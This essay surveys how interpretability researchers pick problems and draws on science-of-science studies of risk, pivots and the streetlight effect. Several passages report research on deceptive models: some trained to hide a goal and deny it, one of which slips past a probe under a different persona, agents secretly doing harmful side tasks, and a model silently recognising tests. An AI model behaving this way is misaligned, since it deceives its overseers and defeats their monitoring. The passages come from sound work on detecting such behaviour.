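# How interpretability researchers choose problems, and whether their choices serve safety

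## What do interpretability researchers study, and when does it serve safety?

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how an AI model produces its behaviour. The need for it comes from the way engineers make these models. If a character in a video game says a line, a programmer put the line there. Nobody writes a language model's answers in that way. Engineers set up a network and a training procedure, the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and the result works without anyone being able to say in detail why. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, likens this to growing a plant: people supply the water and the trellis, but they cannot predict the exact shape. (Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that builds such models and also studies their insides.)

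Many interpretability researchers justify their work on safety grounds. People who understand why a model acts as it does should be better able to notice when it is about to do harm. But researchers study many questions, from how a model finds a rhyme to whether it is lying, and some bear on safety much more than others, so it matters which ones they choose.

### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

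A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are numbers set during training that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes for each input, and they change with every word. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that uses weights and activations to explain a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, lists its practical aims as monitoring models, modifying them, predicting what they will do and improving how developers train them.

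Suppose someone asks two models whether they have a certain hidden goal, and both say no. Researchers have trained one to pursue that goal and deny it, while the other doesn't have the goal and is telling the truth. The transcripts look alike, so reading them won't reveal which model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran this test with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether some piece of information is present. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The FAR.AI probe was larger and read six layers at once. Its training data came from 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known to be false. When a lie was paired with an honest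 denial, the probe gave the lie the higher score 99.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. To change behaviour, researchers can use a steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from the activations. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* the direction, the model continues its computation from *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets how strongly the vector is applied. With the lying model, researchers might look for a direction that represents concealment, subtract it, and see whether the model then admits what it had denied. Anthropic did something similar for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), when its testers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and then ran their behavioural audits on the altered model.

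A circuit is a set of model components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model gets a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal "Dallas" signal activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The lying model presumably has a circuit that leads from the question about its goal to the word "no", and finding it would explain the lie as well as detect it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can name each feature.

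All of these tools need a baseline, the simplest existing method that a new one must beat. For the lying model, an obvious baseline is to ask it whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this on eight models with hidden goals. The median score was 91.3% for the question and 90.8% for the probe. On that test, the probe did no better than asking the model, as long as the person asking could see the probabilities behind the answer.

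### Theories of impact

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a safer outcome. While working at Anthropic, Nanda collected nineteen of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Nanda says the list took one to three hours to write, and in one entry questions whether the field needs a theory of impact at all. Four chains cover most of what later researchers have tried.

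Before a developer releases a model, auditors search its internals for misalignment, meaning goals or habits that its makers did not intend. If they find any, the developer repairs the model or holds it back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built an auditing tool that translates activations into English. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is accurate. The descriptions are sometimes false, so the team checked its conclusions by other means. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass the test. For an audit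 to serve safety, someone at the company must also be willing to delay a release.

Monitoring checks a model while it is in use. A probe flags a suspicious step, a person or another system reviews it, and the developer stops the action before it does damage. Monitoring is not a separate entry on Nanda's list, but it grows out of the entry on detecting deception, which Nanda considered a much lower bar than a full audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the flagging step on AI agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful task alongside their official one. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model they used, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in those episodes than a second language model that read the agent's transcript. The probe was also far cheaper to run, which may matter as much as accuracy,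 since they suspect that developers leave agents unmonitored partly because of the cost. False alarms remain a problem for real deployments.

Interpretability can improve training when researchers notice a fault inside the model, trace it to a cause and remove that cause, so that the next version doesn't have the fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced explanations suggesting that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Nanda's list also includes a bolder version, in which developers build the interpretability tool into training and penalise whatever it detects. Nanda doubted that the tool would keep working, because training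 might teach the model to evade it and continue deceiving. Others who discussed the list disagreed, arguing that a model has to deceive clumsily before it can deceive well, so a tool that catches clumsy deception could prevent training from producing skilled deception.

The longest path from research to safety starts with basic understanding. A researcher learns something about how models work, another uses it to build a better audit or monitor, and a developer adopts the result. FAR.AI's work includes a case where the first step is missing. The team trained a model to nudge enterprise customers toward renting computing power from Bird Labs, a made-up cloud company, and to deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of those denials. When the system prompt said the user was a free customer, the same model still denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers think the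 model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona in some sense does not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who tested only that persona would find almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore say that ambitious auditing with probes has to wait until personas are better understood.

A small group rated the nineteen theories and put basic understanding, as a "force-multiplier" for other safety research, first, detecting deception second and full auditing third. Full auditing was also the most disputed of the highly rated theories. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) later criticized most of the list. In a subsequent review, Nanda still thought it useful to keep several theories in mind, and warned against planning backwards from a single fragile one.

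### A test of relevance

Researchers can give almost any finding a theory of impact if they leave the steps vague enough. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, that interpretability should lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and that authors should say who those people are. This standard counts any goal outside interpretability, including better performance, so a standard for safety has to be narrower. Readers can apply it to any paper by asking who would do what differently if someone solved the paper's problem tomorrow.

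A problem is safety-relevant if specific people could use its solution to better detect, prevent or correct dangerous behaviour in AI models. It is peripheral if researchers could solve it and publish the solution and little would change for safety. Telling the two denials apart is safety-relevant because a company's auditors could then refuse to clear a model that hides a goal. Orgad and colleagues give "could inform safety research" as an example of a vague suggestion. It fails this test because it doesn't specify who would use the research or what they would do with it.

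Basic research is harder to judge by this test, because the person who acts on it is usually another researcher and may act years later. Orgad and colleagues point to a 2021 finding that certain layers of a language model work like a store of keys and values. The finding came with no recommended action, but it shaped later methods for editing what a model knows. The test can allow for many steps between a finding and its use if a researcher can name them. It will still miss findings whose use nobody foresaw, and researchers still disagree about how much weight to give those.

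### Relevance and tractability

How much solving a problem would matter is separate from how likely anyone is to solve it. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, an essay for biologists, Alon (2009) plots problems on two axes, feasibility and interest. If we replace interest with safety relevance, interpretability has examples of every combination of high and low feasibility and safety relevance.

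Catching sabotage by AI agents is both relevant to safety and tractable, because researchers can stage the sabotage themselves, label each step and measure how many a probe catches. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, is tractable but peripheral to safety. Sharkey and colleagues discuss it as a toy problem that researchers solved by working out how a small network does such sums. No developer would release or withhold a product because of the answer. Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is highly relevant, because a regulator could make it a condition of release, but it is also very hard. Orgad and colleagues call it largely unsolved even for models whose weights anyone can download.

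A complete account of how a large model writes verse would be hard to produce and peripheral to safety, since it is difficult to think of a safety decision it would change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it" and found signs that it had already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They made a steering vector from the difference between two descriptions, one about a rabbit and one about a mouse. It redirected the rhyme only about half the time, possibly because the plan is in another layer or spread over several words. The experiment was still useful as a harmless way to check that the tool's explanations connect to what the model does.

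How tractable a problem seems can change while its importance stays the same. Earlier in 2026, a team led by Alan Cooney tested probes on models with hidden goals and found them ineffective. Hollinsworth and colleagues then used more varied data and larger probes in the same setting, and got strong results on most of the models. The problem was equally important both times, so treating the early failure as a sign that it was not worth working on would have confused tractability with importance.

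That confusion is easy to make, because tractable problems lead to papers, which help researchers get jobs. Alon observes that scientists rarely discuss openly how they choose problems, and that this silence lets them choose whatever valued journals will publish. New members of Alon's laboratory are not allowed to commit to a problem during their first three months.

### Why citations do not measure safety value

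A separate field, the science of science, studies how researchers choose problems and what becomes of their choices. Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Science of science*, describe it as the use of large-scale data on papers, careers, collaborations and funding to look for patterns in how science works. Its researchers measure success by what databases record, most often citations and sometimes prizes or grants. A paper usually counts as novel if it combines earlier work in a rare way, and as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the sources it drew on. *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging* (2026) covers 206,130 scientists and about 11 million papers, with a separate analysis of the prize-winning work of 362 Nobel laureates.

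Data on that scale can show a lot about how a choice affects a career or a paper's reception, but much less about whether the work made anything safer. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, conclude that citations reflect scientific impact to a degree, with important limitations, and find no evidence that they reflect a work's soundness, originality or value to society. Traag (2025), in *Science of science*, adds that nobody can observe research quality directly, and that an indicator may stop being valid once people act on it.

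Interpretability's citation record fits this caution. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) traced citations among more than 185,000 papers on language technology and found that interpretability papers were well cited, mostly by people outside the subfield. But the most influential papers outside the subfield cited interpretability findings without being driven by them. Even a paper that did drive later work might have helped someone build a more capable model without improving safety, and a probe that stops an agent from deleting a company's files may never be cited.

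Without a reliable measure of value, a field can spend a long time on less valuable problems. Medicine has counts of illness and death, yet Fortunato and colleagues report that biomedical funding in the United States follows past funding more closely than it follows the burden of disease. Interpretability has no comparable measure, and it has few researchers and little time to spare. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model that might hold a billion or more concepts, that larger models were more complicated still, and that the field needed many more researchers. Models also change quickly, so an answer about one generation may arrive after developers have moved on to the next.

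Mistakes of omission are also hard to see. Journals seldom publish negative results, so scientists mostly hear about the risky ideas that worked. Questions that nobody asked are even harder to notice. If FAR.AI had tested its Bird Labs model only on enterprise customers, the probe would have looked nearly perfect, and the results would have contained no sign of the free-tier persona.

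## What do risky choices and changes of direction pay in science?

Published papers show how often scientists try something new and how their colleagues respond, though failed projects leave few traces. This evidence is relevant to interpretability researchers deciding whether to take on a problem that may come to nothing, or whether to leave a line of work they know well. Nearly all of it measures reward in citations, so it is a better guide to careers than to safety.

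### How often scientists try something new

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied biomedical chemistry using abstracts from MEDLINE, which the US National Library of Medicine labels with the chemicals they concern. They built a network from the 6,455,756 abstracts from 1934 to 2008 that had at least two such labels. Each chemical is a node, and two chemicals are linked from the year after they first appear in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links.

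An algorithm then divided the network into clusters, which roughly match subfields. It simulates a walker moving at random from chemical to chemical along the links and draws a boundary around each region where the walker tends to stay for a long time. The clusters let Foster and colleagues sort every link in a new paper into one of five strategies.

| Strategy | What the paper does |
|---|---|
| Jump | Introduces a chemical that is new to the network |
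| New consolidation | Links two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time |
| New bridge | Links two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time |
| Repeat consolidation | Returns to a known link within a cluster |
| Repeat bridge | Returns to a known link between clusters |

A 2007 article, for example, reported that a short chain of amino acids protects neurons against the poison kainic acid. This counts as a new consolidation because both substances belonged to a neurobiology cluster and no earlier article had linked them.

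Between 1983 and 2008, repeats made up 85.8% of the links in published work, new links between known chemicals 12.4%, and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links for every reported one rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues fitted a model of an average scientist to these counts and concluded that scientists increasingly preferred known links.

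That conclusion depends on how one counts opportunities. Most pairs of chemicals probably have no interesting relationship. If nearly all the additional untried pairs were uninteresting, sensible scientists would have kept their share of new links about the same. Foster and colleagues anticipate this objection. They think plenty of good pairs would remain after scientists discarded the hopeless ones, but they have no direct measure of how many.

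These figures come from the 2013 preprint. In the journal version, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015, repeats were again six times as common as new links, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). A UCLA press release, *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), says that more than 60% of papers contained no new connection. Both figures can be right, because the preprint's 85.8% is a share of links and the 60% is a share of papers. An article about ten chemicals contains 45 pairs, so if one pair is new, the article has a new connection even though 98% of its links are repeats. Counted by paper, the literature looks less conservative than the preprint's headline number suggests, since over a third of papers may have contained something new. Some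 of that novelty is spurious, because the method treats any two chemicals in the same article as related even if the article mentions them for unrelated reasons.

Prizewinners published more risky work than typical scientists. Foster and colleagues compiled the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and examined what each had written in the 30 years before the award. Winners of the most prestigious prizes, including the Nobel, introduced new chemicals and made new links within clusters more often than typical scientists did. The most highly cited papers had a similar profile. These findings don't prove that taking risks wins prizes, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether such scientists start more risky projects, choose them with better foresight, or are luckier with them.

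### The break-even sum

Among published papers, those that used rarer, riskier strategies drew more citations on average in the three years after publication, about 2.26 more for a strategy ten times less common. Their citation counts also varied more, so it was harder for a scientist to predict how colleagues would receive such a paper.

To see whether the extra reward covers the extra risk, Foster and colleagues classified whole papers. Those with no new link or chemical (repeat) averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link but no new chemical (new) averaged 11.00, and those with a new chemical (jump) averaged 12.90. A project that fails earns no citations at all. So the expected reward of a strategy *S* is its chance of success multiplied by the mean citations of the papers that result:

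*E*(*S*) = *p*(*S*) × *c*(*S*)

A scientist who cares only about expected citations will be indifferent between a new project and a repeat when *p*(new) × 11.00 equals *p*(repeat) × 8.38, which means the new project is 0.76 times as likely to succeed as the repeat. For a jump, the ratio is 8.38 / 12.90, or 0.65. If repeats succeed 80% of the time, a new project has to succeed 61% of the time to match a repeat's expected citations, and a jump has to succeed 52% of the time.

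Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that untested ideas do so well, and concluded that repeats are probably the best choice for anyone who wants to maximise citations. They had no data on failure rates, so this conclusion is a judgement. Scientists also take more risks than that reasoning would recommend. Foster and colleagues explain this by saying that some scientists occasionally gamble on extraordinary recognition, which Foster calls "playing for posterity" in the UCLA release.

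A jump can be the better choice for society but not for the scientist when its success is worth more to other people than to the scientist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a successful jump is worth five times as much to society as a successful repeat, and repeats still succeed 80% of the time. A jump with a 16% chance of success then has the same expected value to society as a repeat, since 0.16 × 5 equals 0.80 × 1. If the chance is between 16% and 52%, the jump is better than a repeat for society but worse for the scientist. At 30%, for example, the jump brings the scientist an expected 3.9 citations, compared with 6.7 from the repeat, but gives society an expected 1.5 units of value, compared with 0.8. An attempt to show that a language model contains no dangerous mechanism may well fall in this range.

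The conflict gets worse if a jump takes longer than a repeat. If it takes twice as long, the scientist gives up two repeats, which together bring 13.4 expected citations, for a paper that averages 12.90 when it works. Even a jump that was certain to work would then bring the scientist slightly fewer expected citations, while society would still break even at a 32% chance of success.

These findings don't show that risk is good in itself. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), two Stanford researchers comment on a companion paper that used similar data to simulate how a whole field could search more efficiently. Daniele Fanelli doubts that an observational study can show whether scientists choose conservative experiments because of bad incentives or for good scientific reasons. John Ioannidis adds that synthesis and gradual progress sometimes matter more than disruption.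 These cautions also apply to the five-to-one ratio above. A repeat that shows whether a safety test works could easily be worth more than a jump that introduces another test.

### The failures nobody counts

These averages cover only projects that ended in a paper. The resulting survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be seen, affects both how much risk scientists seem to take and how much they seem to gain from it.

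New work probably makes up a larger share of what scientists attempt than of what they publish. If each link were a separate project, and new projects were half as likely to be published as repeats, new links would have to make up about 25% of attempts to make up 14.2% of published links. Some of the conservatism that Foster and colleagues found in the literature would then come from new projects' lower success rate rather than from scientists' choices. They acknowledge that their data can't separate the two.

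The citation averages can mislead in the opposite direction. The average of 12.90 citations for papers with new chemicals includes only the risky choices that worked. The scientists who made those choices may also have been unusually good at telling which would work, in which case a young scientist with less experience should expect both a lower chance of success and a smaller reward. The break-even calculation corrects for failure if the failure rate is known, but not for differences between scientists who take such risks and those who don't.

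One way around the missing failures is to ask scientists about ideas before anyone has tried them. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the puzzle behind each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it. Each preprint's author received five hypotheses about their own puzzle to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

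How willing scientists were to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. With the other ratings held constant, the coefficient for probability was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine and weakest in social science. Bao, Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they rated these similar hypotheses as more feasible and probable but less novel.

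This supports the idea that scientists already prefer safer projects before journals and reviewers filter their work. It is weaker evidence about why they do. Scientists could say they would pursue an idea without having to act on it. The ideas were also machine-generated, and more senior scientists were less willing to pursue them, regardless of how they rated them. The team also left out arXiv, where most computing preprints are posted, so the sample provides little direct evidence about machine learning.

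A project can also succeed when its hypothesis is false. Testing whether a monitor misses a certain kind of deception teaches researchers something useful whether the answer is yes or no. A low probability that the hypothesis is true is therefore a poor reason to avoid such a project.

### The cost of changing direction

A scientist can take a risk without leaving familiar ground, and can leave familiar ground without doing anything new. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the distance between a researcher's new paper and that researcher's own earlier work. They list how often the new paper cites each journal, do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years, and compare the two lists:

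pivot size = 1 − (**r** · **r′**) / (|**r**| |**r′**|)

Here **r** is the list for the new paper and **r′** is the list for the earlier ones. A pivot size of 0 means the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 means the two lists have no journals in common. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivot sizes.

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Average citations also fell, from about 30% above the norm for the field and year to about 55% below it. They call this decline the pivot penalty. In a larger sample that ran to 2019, it appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields they tested.

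Hill and colleagues still found the penalty when they compared each researcher's papers with other papers by the same person, so it isn't explained by lasting differences in talent or training between researchers who move often and those who don't. But people may also move when their work is going badly, so the team studied retractions, which give researchers who built on the retracted work a reason to change course that has little to do with their own ability. They took 13,455 retracted papers and compared researchers who had cited them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, excluding anyone who had written one of the retracted papers. After the retractions, the researchers who had cited the retracted papers moved further from their earlier research than the others did, and fewer of their papers were hits.

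Scientists who move far from their earlier work have lower average impact and don't seem to get better odds of a breakthrough in return, at least as measured by citations. Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to reach thresholds from the top 10% of papers to the top 0.1%, and the gap was wider at the higher thresholds. Large pivots therefore don't seem to be the kind of gamble that Foster and colleagues use to explain scientists' risk-taking, in which scientists accept a lower average for a small chance of a huge success.

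To capture some of the failures, Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints released between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published papers, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. Multiplying that two-thirds by the 2.2% hit rate gives a hit rate of roughly 1.5% for finished manuscripts with very large pivots. This figure still excludes projects that researchers abandoned before writing anything. If scientific jumps lost the same share of manuscripts between preprint and publication as large pivots do, they would be left almost exactly at the 0.65 that the break-even calculation requires, with no allowance for experiments that failed earlier.

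The penalty for moving is compatible with the finding that novel papers attract more citations, because work can be new to a field without being new to its author. For example, a chemist who has studied a cluster for twenty years and then adds a substance to it makes a jump but hardly pivots. A large pivot can also involve no jump, as when a chemist repeats a known result in an unfamiliar cluster. The elite prizewinners fit this account, since they were set apart partly by making new links within existing clusters. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who pivot far do tend to combine sources in unusual ways, but usually lack the base of conventional combinations that high-impact papers also have. The penalty remains substantial after accounting for both kinds of combination. Measured by citations, the best-rewarded risks are therefore new ideas in an area the researcher already knows.

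The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers from many fields to one urgent problem. Hill and colleagues judged papers from 2020 by the standing of the journal, because citations had not had time to accumulate. For work on COVID-19, larger pivots were associated with less prominent journals in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for work on other subjects. Urgent demand may reduce the penalty for pivoting in some fields, but many of those fields produced few COVID-19 papers, so the lower percentage could partly be noise.

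### When staying put costs more

Machine learning went through a sudden change of methods in the 2010s. In December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far more accurately than earlier systems. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, then displaced much of the statistical work that had dominated the field. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied what happened to the people who were already there. (Honglin Bao led the study of scientists' ratings as well.)

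The study followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the field's two leading conferences at the time, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their work at those conferences until 2022. It measured persistence by how closely each scientist's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones, using a language model to convert titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that could be compared. Scores could range from 0 to 100, and the average was only about 41. Impact was a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference in the same year. The analysis compares each scientist's results across years, and adjusts for earlier performance and for the number, standing and familiarity of coauthors.

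Before the shift, persistence had no detectable relationship with impact. Afterwards, scientists who stuck to familiar work tended to publish more papers but attract less attention for each one. An additional 10 points of persistence went with about 0.28 more papers a year and a fall of 1.77 percentile points in citation rank. The chance of a paper in the top 5% or 10% was highest among scientists who had moved furthest. Hill and colleagues found the reverse for pivots in science as a whole.

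The penalty for persisting was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, reaching about 2.8 percentile points for every 10 points of persistence in 2022. Part of the penalty arose because papers on declining topics attract fewer citations, whoever writes them. It shrank by about a fifth when Bao, Lu and Li ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year. They can't say how much of the rest reflects differences in the quality of the work and how much reflects reviewers' preference for deep learning.

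When the team multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the total still rose steadily with persistence. A scientist who wanted to maximize that total would have done best to stay close to earlier work, even in the middle of the revolution. The most productive scientists did tend to stay closest to their earlier work, as did those with large, long-standing teams, and they had the most output to lose by moving.

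The evidence that persistent scientists have less impact is weaker than the evidence that they publish more. In another analysis, the team paired 926 persistent scientists with similar ones who had moved more. The persistent scientists published about 0.84 more papers a year, and their impact was about one percentile point lower, a gap that chance could easily produce. The team notes that this design has less statistical power because it gives each person a single label for the whole decade.

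Survivorship bias is a concern here too, because the data include a scientist in a given year only if they had a paper at one of the two conferences. The number who did fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. When Bao, Lu and Li added back the scientists who left, assuming they would have kept their earlier level of impact, the penalty for persisting became slightly larger. This accounts for people who left, but not for rejected papers by people who stayed. If a statistician tried deep learning three times and only the best attempt was accepted, the data would contain one successful move and no failures.

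### How both results can hold

The pivot penalty is an average over nearly all of science across several decades. In most fields and years, a researcher's knowledge keeps its value, and someone who leaves gives it up. After 2012, some of what machine learning researchers knew lost value even for those who stayed put. Researchers who moved could therefore do better relative to those who stayed, even if moving was still hard.

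Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty in the larger areas of computer science, though a few small areas showed the opposite. Machine learning is therefore not simply an exception. They also warn that their measure of pivots works less well in computer science, because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. A researcher who cites the same conference every year can appear to have changed direction.

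The two measures can also give different results for the same move. Suppose a researcher who has always worked on image recognition replaces a statistical method with a neural network. The language model that Bao, Lu and Li used would register a departure from earlier work, because the abstract describes different methods. But if the paper still cites many of the same journals, the measure that Hill and colleagues used would show a small pivot. Many of the successful moves in the machine learning study may have been new methods applied to problems the researchers already understood.

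The results also differ in size, though the scales aren't directly comparable. Raising persistence from 25 to 50, a range that covers most of the machine learning scientists, was associated with a fall of about 4.4 percentile points after 2012. In science as a whole, the average paper falls from the 58th percentile to the 36th from the smallest pivots to the largest. Nothing in the machine learning study suggests that moving to a distant field would have helped.

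In both studies, researchers who changed direction published less. Hill and colleagues found that more of these researchers' preprints never became papers, and Bao, Lu and Li found that they published fewer papers each year. For someone on a short contract who needs publications soon, that may matter more than whether the papers would eventually attract more citations.

### A researcher whose method is ageing

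An interpretability researcher might spend four years on one kind of tool for reading activations, then find that newer models are harder to read with it and that a cheaper baseline does nearly as well. The pivot study predicts that a large move, such as into computer security, will probably lower the researcher's chances of publishing and of writing a hit paper. The deep learning study predicts that if the whole field is abandoning the method, a researcher who stays with it will keep publishing, but each paper will matter less to other researchers.

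Which prediction applies depends on whether only the tool is ageing or the whole field is moving to something else. In 2012, most machine learning researchers did not see the change coming. Even after it began, citations would have been a poor guide, because persisting with the old approach made a negligible difference to them for the first three years. On that timetable, a researcher who waits for citations to fall before moving would lose several years. A more direct signal for interpretability researchers is whether the tool still beats the baseline on a task that someone needs done.

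The retraction evidence seems closest to this case, because those researchers also saw work they relied on lose value. But Hill and colleagues compared them with researchers who relied on work that was still sound. The comparison can show that losing that support and moving is worse than never losing it, but not whether those who moved would have done better by staying, which is what the researcher with the ageing tool needs to know.

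Both studies are compatible with a smaller change, in which a researcher keeps the problem but changes the method. A researcher who has used the old tool to look for hidden goals already knows how to build test models, which false alarms to expect and what an auditor needs, and can use all of that with a new method. New collaborators can supply some of what the researcher lacks. After 2013, machine learning teams brought in more people they had not worked with before as they adapted. Hill and colleagues also found that papers with new coauthors tended to have more impact, although the pivot penalty persisted among these papers.

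Sometimes the more safety-relevant problem is far from a researcher's current work. The hit rates give a rough idea of how much more valuable it must be to justify the move, if we generously assume that hits track useful results. The smallest moves produce hits 3.4 times as often as the largest, so a problem that requires a very large move would have to be at least 3.4 times as valuable as one close by. Including preprints that are never published raises the figure to about five. The difference in value between a peripheral problem close by and a safety-relevant one further away could easily be larger than that, but a researcher who made the move would still get fewer papers and citations.

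## Do available tools and data draw researchers to the wrong problems?

Researchers choosing a problem usually know what others have found and which tools are ready to use. This saves time, but it can also draw a whole field toward the same few questions. The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data or tools already exist instead of where the best answer is likely to be. It is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that even rational people can search in much the same way, and that accurate information can leave a group worse off.

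### How a good lead can narrow a search

In Hoelzemann and colleagues' model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how common each kind is, but not which project is which. People choose in turn over two rounds. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth, and in the second they can switch to the best one found so far. Two people who choose the same project both receive its full value, so there is no penalty for following someone else. This roughly fits science, where follow-on projects get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first, according to an estimate the paper cites.

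In an example from the paper, five people face five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. With no other information, people do best by spreading out over all five. Each project is worth 3.6 on average, and the chance that at least one is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If someone finds a project worth 15, everyone moves to it in the second round.

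Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. A person who explores instead gives up 6 for an expected 3.6, a loss of 2.4. In return, they have a 20% chance of finding a project that pays 9 more in the second round, which is worth 1.8. In general, people stay with the known project when

*M* − (*p*<sub>L</sub>*L* + *p*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *p*<sub>H</sub>*H*) > *p*<sub>H</sub>(*H* − *M*)

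Here *L*, *M* and *H* are the three values, and each *p* is the probability of the corresponding value. Since 2.4 is more than 1.8, all five people take the known project twice. But a discovery would have helped all five, so one person's exploring would have been worth 9 to the group in the second round, for a loss of 2.4 in the first.

| What everyone knows at the start | Chance of finding a project worth 15 | Expected total for the group |
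|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 73.2 |
| One project is worth 0 | 59% | 67.4 |
| One project is worth 6 | 0% | 60.0 |
| One project is worth 15 | 100% | 150.0 |

Some of these differences arise because the revealed project is no longer a random draw. Correcting for that makes the harm larger. If one project is worth 6 but nobody knows it, the group can expect 77.0.

The result depends on how common the best projects are. If the chance that a project is worth 15 falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance that it is worthless rises by 10 percentage points, knowing about the medium project no longer hurts the group. If the best projects are common enough, people explore without encouragement.

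Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in a preregistered online experiment with 180 participants, who played for money in groups of five. Each group searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds, worth 1, 6 and 11 in one version. In some rounds, participants saw at the start what one mountain contained. When they saw a ruby, the share of unknown mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower than for groups with no information. In rounds with a diamond, groups that saw a ruby were 56 percentage points less likely to find the diamond. Seeing a topaz made no detectable difference.

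Groups that saw a ruby earned only about 5% less, partly because they could choose a ruby they knew was there instead of risking a topaz, and partly because a diamond was worth less than twice as much as a ruby. The loss would be greater for a discovery that is worth far more to society than to the person who makes it, because the extra value would not give anyone more reason to explore.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain were paid, seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this estimate was statistically uncertain. When only the first person was paid, the effect disappeared because participants had to spread out anyway.

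### Genes that looked promising early

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real research on the genes that cause disease. They used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases, and counted links in the top 10% as breakthroughs and those in the next 30% as medium-value. For each disease, they took the best link found by 2000 and checked whether a breakthrough had followed by 2019.

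Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, shows how a decent lead might delay the search for a better one. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and much of the later work pursued that link. The cause was a different gene, ABCA1, which scientists identified only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

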